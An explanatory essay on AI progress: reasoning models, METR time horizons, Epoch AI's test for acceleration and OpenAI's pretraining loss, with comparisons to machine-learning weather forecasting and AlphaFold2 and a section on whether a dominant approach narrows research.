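OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Earlier LLMs could write out intermediate steps if a user asked for them, but OpenAI trained o1 to do so. In outline, the training repeats three steps:

1. A pretrained model attempts a problem many times, writing out its reasoning before each answer.
2. A program checks the answers, for example by running the model's code on test cases.
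3. The training procedure changes the model's weights so that reasoning like that in the successful attempts becomes more likely.

Reasoning models also use more computation per answer, because they may write thousands of tokens before reaching a conclusion. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and later training as making it accessible. A "harness", the software around the model, then helps the model apply that knowledge.

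Around the same time, prominent researchers said that pretraining was reaching its limits. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. A month later he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to learn from. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, a 2025 essay, observed that pretraining seemed to bring weaker returns than before, and that GPT-5 probably did not use a much better pretrained model. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) attributed the slowdown to the prohibitive cost of larger models and more data.

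### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, however long the model takes. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

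*p* = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, the formula simplifies to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*). A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks.

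According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

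The rate of growth is better established than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons, however, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that reviewers judged that at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Equal ratios also may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

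### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether progress had sped up on four metrics:

| Metric | What it combines or measures | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Results from many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | Length of software tasks | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
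| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks, with five attempts and no external tools | No |

Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric. One was a straight line, one used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and one allowed a single bend. The other five could keep steepening, and the most extreme reached infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past results closely and still predict badly, so Epoch compared the curves' predictions. It fitted each curve to the models available up to a certain date, measured its error on the next six months of results, then added one observation and repeated. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevented frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

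On the first three metrics, separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. When a new method starts behind an older one and overtakes it, the frontier's slope changes but there is no jump. Reasoning training can produce a jump because developers apply it to models that are already near the frontier.

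Epoch gave several reasons for caution. Some of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. More reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, and the analysis cannot separate their effects. The three metrics that accelerated also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because such training had not focused on working within its tight limits on attempts and tools. But WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little data to detect a modest change reliably.

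Later results support the caution about checkable tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The timing only roughly fits the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and a smaller one in METR's time horizons to October. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, compared companies in late 2026 and found that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, about two, only in late 2025.

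nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration was the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, made a year later. METR has a different explanation. As Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI systems doing research. If nostalgebraist is right, each company gets one such increase in speed when it adopts the new method, and a second increase would need a different cause.

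### OpenAI's pretraining record

Capability scores mix the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, but pretraining loss isolates the effect of pretraining. The better a model predicts the next token, the lower this loss is. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's record of the loss, also called log-perplexity, which OpenAI had measured on code from its own software that it kept out of training.

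GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, or 40 per cent. The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics was at about 0.76, or 47 per cent. These differences look small, but they are averages over many tokens, most of which may be easy for every model.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, it fell more in the nine months to November 2026 (about 0.12) than in four years at the earlier pace (0.09).

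Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress over that period came from reasoning and other post-training, so Sutskever and others had described the trend at OpenAI fairly well. But the loss then fell faster than before, which shows that the slow period did not mean pretraining had reached a limit.

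One explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and newly available computing power. Raschka recalls that most of the attention was on reinforcement learning, while pretraining seemed boring. Both accounts suggest that the plateau reflected the work OpenAI was doing, or failing to do, as much as the method's potential. gw presents this only as a baseline that other explanations should have to beat, and AI help with research could also have contributed.

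The measurements are open to doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could also distort the results. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and an uncorrected comparison would understate the progress between those two models. That could make the early trend look flatter than it was, but it would not explain the fall among the later models.

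Like OpenAI, Anthropic continued to improve its pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, which also falls over time.

### A forecast that progress would level off

Before OpenAI published its record, Ge and colleagues tried to separate the two methods using METR's time horizons. Their model was

*h* = *γ*₁ × *b* × (1 + *γ*₂*r*)

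where *h* is the horizon, *b* is the ability of the base model and *r* is the quality of its reasoning. For a model without reasoning training, *r* is 0 and only the base counts. In their preferred version, *b* and *r* each follow an S-curve over time, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are constants that the data determine.

The researchers fitted this to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. They estimated that the base curve had passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in November 2024, and that the reasoning curve would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until July 2026 and then levelled off.

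Ge and colleagues offered this as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, not as a firm prediction. Their model fitted the past horizons better than METR's trend did, with an average squared error of 204 instead of 340. They warned that the comparison was unfair, because their model had more adjustable parameters and they tested it on the data they had used to fit it. They also said a new breakthrough could keep growth going.

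Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows that the next model released was already above the forecast's curve. It compares the mistake with official forecasts of solar power, which kept predicting that growth was about to level off. In November 2026, five months after the supposed inflection point for reasoning, the time horizons METR measures were still doubling about twice as fast as in its original seven-month trend.

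The model predicted slow improvement in the base after 2024, which matched what was happening inside OpenAI. It went wrong because an S-curve can only keep slowing after its inflection point, so it could not represent pretraining speeding up again. Ge and colleagues had allowed for a breakthrough, and the improvements of 2026 could count as one. But a forecast with that exception is hard to use, because nobody can tell in advance whether a method that has slowed down will recover.

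The speed-up in pretraining may also explain why another prediction failed. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that horizons were growing faster because reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in scale, a one-time gain that would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The commenter thought this catch-up was almost complete with Grok 4, released in July 2025. Growth stayed fast well after that, although better pretraining could account for part of it.

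### Why improvements to both methods count

When two approaches are rivals, the frontier follows the better one, and later gains on the other add nothing unless something carries over. Ge and colleagues' formula works differently, because the base multiplies whatever reasoning adds. In a simplified version, *h* = *b* × *r*, where *r* is now the factor by which reasoning lengthens the tasks a model can finish. Taking logarithms gives

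ln *h* = ln *b* + ln *r*

so the growth rates of the two parts add up. Suppose a base model can handle 10-minute tasks and reasoning doubles this to 20 minutes. The base then doubles every year, while the reasoning factor doubles every six months:

| Year | Base | Reasoning factor | Horizon if both improve | Horizon if work on the base stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 min | 2 | 20 min | 20 min |
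| 1 | 20 min | 8 | 160 min | 80 min |
| 2 | 40 min | 32 | 1,280 min | 320 min |
| 3 | 80 min | 128 | 10,240 min | 1,280 min |

If work on the older method stops, the horizon after three years is one-eighth of what it would have been, even though the newer method improves twice as fast throughout. Improving the base also becomes more valuable as reasoning gets better. An extra 10 minutes of base ability adds 20 minutes to the horizon in year 0 and 1,280 minutes in year 3.

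Real models partly fit this picture. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so reasoning can improve a great deal while the base stays the same. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among those whose base models had equal loss, Epoch's index rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Better pretraining therefore accounts for roughly half of the progress, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

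OpenAI's recent models are harder to reconcile with such an even split. If half of their progress had come from pretraining, a sevenfold acceleration in that half should have made the index rise about four times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch's index nor a similar one called MCI shows a break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A given fall in loss on OpenAI's code also may not always bring the same gain in capability.

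Researchers disagree about how much better pretrained models still need to become. Pachocki thinks the other methods mostly make use of the intelligence that pretraining creates. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, very large gains would still be possible if work on pretraining stopped, even if continuing it would bring them sooner.

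Moving people to the newer method can still make sense even though the two methods' gains multiply, because both draw on the same researchers and computers. In the example above, stopping work on the base model loses one doubling a year, so moving people speeds up progress only if it adds more than one doubling a year to reasoning. OpenAI may have met that condition at first, since o3 came only eleven months after GPT-4o. The condition gets harder to meet as the easiest improvements to reasoning run out and unused ideas for pretraining accumulate.

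## Weather forecasting and protein structure: new methods that depend on old ones

Like reinforcement learning, which builds on pretraining, machine learning in weather forecasting and biology depends on older methods. Machine-learning weather models now beat physics-based ones on most standard measures, and AlphaFold2 predicts protein shapes that would take months or years to find by experiment. But these systems learned from data that the older methods produced, and most of the weather models still need a physics-based estimate of current weather to start from.

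### How physics-based forecasting works

Since the mid-twentieth century, forecasters have predicted the weather by solving equations for how air moves and exchanges heat. A computer divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid, with values for temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at each point. From these it calculates the state of the atmosphere a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. Forecasting centres also run the model dozens of times from slightly different starting points, and use the spread of this ensemble to estimate how uncertain the forecast is.

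The starting point is hard to establish, because satellites, aircraft and weather stations don't observe every point on the grid. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) combines observations with a short forecast from its physics model, a process called data assimilation. For a single temperature, the principle is

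best estimate = *f* + *K*(*o* − *f*), with *K* = *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

where *f* is the forecast, *o* is the observation, and *a* and *b* are their typical errors. Suppose the model forecasts 10°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer with a typical error of 1 degree reads 13°C. Then *K* is 0.8 and the best estimate is 12.4°C. If the two errors are independent, the estimate's typical error is about 0.9 degrees, lower than that of either source. ECMWF does this for the whole atmosphere at once. The result, called an analysis, also covers places where nobody measured anything, because the physics model carries information there from elsewhere.

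Meteorologists can apply the same procedure to old observations to produce a consistent record of past weather, called a reanalysis. ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis goes back to 1940 and has grid points about 31 km apart.

### Learning from reconstructed weather

Physics-based weather models improve with more computing power, but they can't learn directly from past weather. Google DeepMind's GraphCast is a neural network that does this by training on reanalysis data. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model beat the most accurate operational system that issues a single forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and produced a 10-day forecast in under a minute.

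ECMWF then built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In the first, the network receives the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and learns to predict the state six hours ahead, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022. In the second, it is trained to forecast from its own predictions, up to 72 hours ahead, using ECMWF's more recent and more detailed analyses. To make a 10-day forecast, AIFS repeats the six-hour step 40 times, which takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) puts the energy efficiency of AIFS at about 1,000 times that of conventional systems.

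The network has no built-in knowledge of physics, and an early version sometimes predicted negative rainfall. ECMWF's engineers added a final layer that turns negative values into zero, and rainfall forecasts improved substantially.

### Why forecasting centres run both

AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025, and an ensemble version followed in July. ECMWF still runs its physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), alongside it, partly because AIFS needs the analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, to start a forecast. *AIFS* (2024) notes that learned models relied on physics-based starting conditions for real-time forecasts.

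The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced learned global weather models in December 2025. Its staff trained GraphCast further on NOAA's own analyses, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). A spokesperson told CBS News that the new models are not meant to replace the physics-based one.

Combining learned and physics-based models also improves forecasts. ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that NOAA's learned ensemble stays useful 18 to 24 hours further ahead than its physics ensemble, and that combining the two consistently beats either one. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) tested a closer combination, in which the learned model AIFS steers the large-scale weather patterns in the physics-based IFS. This extended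 the IFS's useful range by up to 12 to 18 hours outside the tropics and by about a day and a half within them. Physics-based models therefore still contribute to the best available forecasts, as Gaussian mixtures briefly did to the best speech recognition systems.

### Record heat

A global study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that learned models underestimated how often records fall and by how much, especially for heat, suggesting that physics models still had an advantage in extreme weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34 degrees or a record 40. A network trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 37, and will never predict the record. A single run of a physics model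 will give something near 34 or 40, so it will sometimes get the record right.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, using land temperatures in 2022. They assessed the forecast probability of a record with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent better than the IFS ensemble three days ahead. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45 per cent of records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the IFS figure to 9 to 16 per cent, but improved its Brier score by only 14 per cent.

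The size of the lead depends on the data used to check the forecasts. Those results use ECMWF's analyses. When the forecasts were checked against weather station measurements, WeatherNext 2's advantage three days ahead fell to 10 per cent, and against ERA5 the learned models did worse than the IFS on some tests. The study also covers only one variable and one year, and ECMWF has since upgraded the IFS ensemble. But Biegert, Allen and colleagues adjusted for the same unfairness in models that issue a single forecast in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), and they also found that learned models were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

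Wind is an exception. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ECMWF's two ensembles with station measurements of wind speed 10 metres above the ground. Before statistical correction, the physics ensemble was substantially better at every forecast length tested.

### What AlphaFold2 replaced

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and its function depends on the shape the chain folds into. Mohnen and Gans explain why that shape is hard to calculate in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (2026). A chain of 100 amino acids could take more than 10¹⁰⁰ shapes, and no scoring rule could reliably pick the right one from the many that look almost as plausible. Biologists therefore relied on experiments, such as scattering X-rays from a crystal of the protein. Determining a single structure could cost $100,000 to $300,000.

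Before AlphaFold2, the most reliable way to predict a protein's structure by computer was to copy the known structure of a closely related protein. Methods that didn't need such a template simulated the physics of folding or used statistical patterns from known structures, but they were far less reliable and worked only for small proteins.

Researchers compare prediction methods at a contest called CASP, held every two years, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The main score is

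GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If these percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 89.5. On the hardest proteins, the best teams scored only about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 had a median of 87 at CASP14 in 2020. Its median over all proteins was 92.4, close to the accuracy of experiments.

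AlphaFold2 was trained on experimental structures from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and on its own most confident predictions. It also uses the sequences of related proteins from many species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so changes that occur together suggest which parts of the chain are close. Decades of experiments and gene sequencing supplied these structures and sequences.

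### Experiments after AlphaFold2

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that laboratories kept determining protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate after DeepMind released its predictions in July 2021. The number of papers reporting such experiments also stayed steady.

Predicted protein structures make experiments easier. X-ray measurements record how strong the scattered waves are but not how they line up, so researchers need an approximate structure to interpret them. They used to take one from a similar protein that had already been solved, but they can now use a prediction instead. According to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, the probability of starting from an approximate structure rose by 21 percentage points for proteins with no solved relative. Researchers also still need experiments to check the predictions. A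 team working with Berkeley Lab found that AlphaFold's predictions are often very accurate, but that many parts disagree with data from crystals.

Hill and Stein caution that steady output may not be the best use of money. Many experimenters have permanent posts and may prefer the work they trained for. Better models might also replace more experiments later.

Studies disagree about whether AlphaFold2 led biologists towards unfamiliar proteins:

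| Study | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts confidently and those it does not | 41% more structures in total and 64% more for proteins already solved, but no rise in first structures and fewer new folds |
| Sun and colleagues | The whole field before and after 2021 | A long decline in the share of novel proteins stopped |
| Innovation Growth Lab | Researchers who use AlphaFold2 and typical structural biologists | Over 40% more novel structures from users |

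The 41 per cent rise is consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total. If laboratories used to solve 100 structures a year for well-predicted proteins and 100 for badly predicted ones, and now solve 117 and 83, the first group has risen by 41 per cent relative to the second, but the total is still 200.

The disagreement about novelty is harder to resolve. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, estimate that by late 2024 the share of novel proteins was 4.4 percentage points above its earlier trend. They count a protein as novel if nobody had previously solved the structure of one whose sequence was at least 70 per cent identical. Such a protein can still have a familiar fold, so laboratories may be studying more new proteins while finding fewer new shapes. The Innovation Growth Lab finding quoted by Google DeepMind (2025) is weaker evidence,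 because people with unusual projects may be more likely to use AlphaFold2.

The shift is clearer outside structural biology. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that had one. Early drug development showed no similar rise.

Less is known about what researchers moved on to. Hill and Stein cite a study by Cavalli, which found that after the first AlphaFold, prediction laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists. They also cite a study by Yu, which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2, and that this widened the gap in citations between them and their colleagues. We can't tell from either finding how many people gave up simulating folding from physics. Simulation was of little further use for predicting a protein's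 final shape, but it can still be used to study how a protein moves, which a single predicted shape does not show.

### If the old method stopped

Even after the crossing point, abandoning the older approach can slow the frontier if the newer one uses the older one's output. In the earlier example of two independent rivals, the new approach scored 72 points in year 4 and gained 8 points a year. Suppose instead that 3 of those 8 points come from better data that the old approach produces. If work on the old approach stops in year 4, the frontier rises by only 5 points a year and reaches 87 in year 7 instead of 96. Nobody could foresee this loss by comparing the two approaches' scores, because the old approach is behind the whole time.

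How soon the loss of an old method affects a new one depends on what the new one needs it for. If ECMWF stopped data assimilation, AIFS would have no analysis to start the next day's forecast from. If laboratories stopped determining structures, AlphaFold2 would work as well as before, but its successors would have no new structures to learn from and nobody could check their predictions on unfamiliar proteins, though it might take years for anyone to notice. Mohnen and Gans add that a laboratory choosing its next protein has little reason to consider how useful the structure will be for training later AI systems. Even if funding isn't cut, laboratories may therefore determine too few of the unusual structures those systems would learn most from.

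In weather forecasting, improvements to the physics model can still benefit learned models through their training data. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) describes a successor to ERA5 that incorporates nearly a decade of further research and has grid points 14 km apart. The first data are due towards the end of 2027. Wessel and colleagues found that models trained on ECMWF's newer analyses reproduce temperature differences in mountains that ERA5 smooths out, so finer training data changes what a model learns.

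How much forecasts will improve is uncertain. In *Transforming NOAA Data Assimilation with Machine Learning* (2026), NOAA's Science Advisory Board called for a new high-resolution reanalysis, but acknowledged that nobody has clearly established how much a model's skill depends on the resolution and length of its training data. The board cites a model that used only seven variables on a coarse grid, yet its forecasts about a week ahead were nearly as good as those of the leading models. If that is typical, another decade of work on reanalyses might add little to ordinary forecasts, though the board thinks forecasting extreme weather may need more data.

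### Forecasting from observations alone

Some researchers expect learned models to do without physics models. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, argue that a network trained on reanalyses inherits the errors of the physics model that helped produce those reanalyses. Their Microsoft system, ObsCast, learns only from observations. One network turns readings from satellites, radar and weather stations into a complete map of current conditions, and a second learns from these maps to forecast up to 18 hours ahead.

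Over the United States, ObsCast had lower errors than three operational physics models for wind and humidity near the ground throughout the 18-hour forecast. For temperature measured at stations, it fell slightly behind the best of the three after 14 hours. Its errors grew near the Canadian border because it has no continuous information about weather arriving from outside the region. Longer forecasts need a model of the whole globe, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that global models trained only on observations were still well behind physics-based ones.

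ECMWF is working on that problem too. In November 2026 it described a prototype that makes real-time forecasts from the latest 30 hours of observations and was trained without any analysis or reanalysis. If such systems catch up, forecasters could retire the physics model without losing accuracy, though they would still need satellites and weather stations. Protein structure prediction has no equivalent shortcut, because the older experimental methods supply the observations.

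### Money and staff

There is some evidence that physics-based forecasting is losing people, but little evidence that AI is the cause. NOAA's Science Advisory Board reports in *Options for framing NOAA weather and water modeling as a foundational component* (2026) that recent US federal budget cuts have depleted modelling expertise at NOAA and across the country. The board considers NOAA slow to adopt AI, so the cuts don't look like a transfer from physics-based forecasting to AI.

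*Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists reassigning current NOAA staff among the ways to build expertise in AI. The strategy leaves out budgets and keeps the goal of a global modelling system with 3 km resolution, updated every hour. A US Senate bill on AI forecasting, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, would require NOAA to keep supporting observations, data assimilation and physics-based models.

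So far, the steady output of experiments in structural biology does not suggest that funders have withdrawn. The Protein Structure Initiative, the largest American programme to solve structures from unexplored protein families, did end, but in 2017, three years before AlphaFold2.

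## Whether a dominant approach narrows research and slows the next breakthrough

Weather forecasts made by machine learning would stop within a day if nobody ran the older system that supplies their starting point. A future approach to AI may also depend on research that is neglected today, but the harm would take longer to appear, when the approach needs ideas or skills that nobody has maintained. Economists and philosophers have theories about when this happens, and several groups have looked for evidence of it by counting the topics and words in published papers.

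### Two theories of where breakthroughs come from

The economist Joseph Schumpeter used "creative destruction" for growth in which each innovation makes its predecessor obsolete. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned this into a mathematical model in 1992, and shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. In their model innovations arrive at random, and each one multiplies productivity by a factor *γ*. If each of *n* researchers makes *λ* innovations a year on average, then

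average growth rate = *λn* ln *γ*

With 100 researchers, *λ* = 0.002 and *γ* = 1.2, an innovation arrives about every five years and productivity grows by 3.6 per cent a year.

The innovator earns a monopoly profit *π* until someone else's innovation replaces it. At an interest rate *r*, this income is worth *π*/(*r* + *λn*), where *λn* is the average rate at which replacements arrive. At 5 per cent interest, a profit of $10 million a year would be worth $200 million if it lasted for ever, but only $40 million if a replacement arrives every five years on average. The innovator ignores the loss to the company it replaces and the benefit to whoever builds on its work later, so a market may do too much research or too little. Nobody needs the old technology again once it is replaced. Growth depends on how many researchers there are, not on how they divide their time among approaches.

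Recombination theories, such as Martin Weitzman's from 1998, treat a new idea as a combination of old ones. Twenty ideas form 190 pairs but ten form only 45, so losing half the ideas removes about three quarters of the pairs. Most pairs are useless, but researchers can't tell in advance which ones. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) gives the example of AlphaGo, which combined deep reinforcement learning with traditional tree search and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

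Weitzman allowed the stock of ideas to grow, but Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that it can also shrink. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, its people gradually lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing. Some researchers attribute this to having too few people to pass the skills on. AI has a huge number of researchers, but Lu and colleagues think it can suffer a similar loss if they all learn the same skills. One weakness of the comparison is that AI researchers leave papers and code behind, so a dormant approach can recover, but only if someone knows enough about it to see that it would be useful.

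Individual researchers have little reason to prevent such a loss. Someone who keeps working on a second-best approach bears the whole burden, while most of the benefit goes to other people, perhaps decades later. Klinger and colleagues cite economic models in which researchers concentrate on the dominant technology even when everyone would gain from preserving an alternative.

### How sharing results can lead everyone to the worse option

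A community can also drop a good approach too early when all its members want only to find the best one. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this with scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better on the results they have seen, and learns nothing more about a method once everyone has stopped using it.

Suppose four laboratories know that an old method works 50 per cent of the time. A new one works 60 per cent of the time, but nobody knows this yet. Each laboratory tries the new method ten times, and by bad luck they get 3, 4, 4 and 7 successes. If they pool their results, they have 18 successes in 40 trials, or 45 per cent, so all four return to the old method and nobody discovers the mistake. If each laboratory sees only its own results, three give up but the fourth continues. After a few hundred trials, it will have good evidence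 that the new method is better and can persuade the others.

If the laboratories pooled their results, the overall success rate would fall below 50 per cent about 7 per cent of the time. If four laboratories kept their results separate, the chance that all of them would get fewer than five successes is less than 0.1 per cent. But about half the time, at least one of the separate laboratories would wrongly go back to the old method while the others continued with the new one. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) reports the same trade-off in computer simulations, where communities whose members knew less about one another's results could be more reliable but were slower to agree.

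In 2010 Zollman illustrated the problem with stomach ulcers. For about thirty years after a large 1954 study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most doctors rejected the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, which turned out to be largely correct. He also showed that stubbornness can have the same effect as limited communication, because scientists with extreme initial beliefs keep testing an unpopular method. A community with both stubborn scientists and limited communication may never agree. Zollman wrote that variety should last long enough to prevent hasty rejection, but not "so long as to hinder the convergence to one action" (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*).

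The result depends heavily on how hard the methods are to tell apart. If the new method in the example worked 80 per cent of the time, four laboratories that pooled their results would almost never reject it. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) examines the model under other assumptions and finds that limiting communication helps only under some of them. Pöyhönen's *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (2017) uses a different model and similarly finds that variety helps only if the problem is difficult enough.

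AlexNet's lead over its rivals was too large for researchers to dismiss it by mistake. That mistake is more likely with a method that helps only at large scale, because researchers who share discouraging results from small experiments may all abandon it before anyone tries a larger version.

### Counting ideas in 7.2 million papers

Lu and colleagues looked for evidence of depletion in 7,180,635 English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers were distributed among these keywords. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if one keyword dominates. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. For comparison, four keywords with shares of 10, 19, 30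 and 41 per cent have a coefficient of 0.26, and shares of 8, 16, 28 and 48 per cent give 0.33. Research became noticeably more concentrated, but a rise of this size still leaves plenty of room for minority topics.

The team also followed 3.7 million authors. Each year, it assigned each author to AI, systems or theory according to the subject of most of their papers, and it counted a switch whenever the assignment changed. Of 918,862 switches, 54 per cent were into AI. The other 46 per cent include every move out of AI, so moves in outnumbered moves out by at least 70,000.

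These figures cover all 36 years, and the AI category includes fuzzy logic, evolutionary algorithms and QR codes. A database researcher who takes up any of these counts as moving into AI, though that doesn't make AI research narrower. The probability of switching peaked almost 32 years after a researcher's first publication, which for many people is close to retirement, although Lu and colleagues describe the typical switcher as mid-career.

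Reviewers' confidence in their judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to newcomers and partly to papers that use AI methods outside the reviewer's expertise. The trend is hard to interpret because only one of the 45 venues, the International Conference on Learning Representations, has reviews from the whole period, and most of the others enter the data only in 2023 or 2024.

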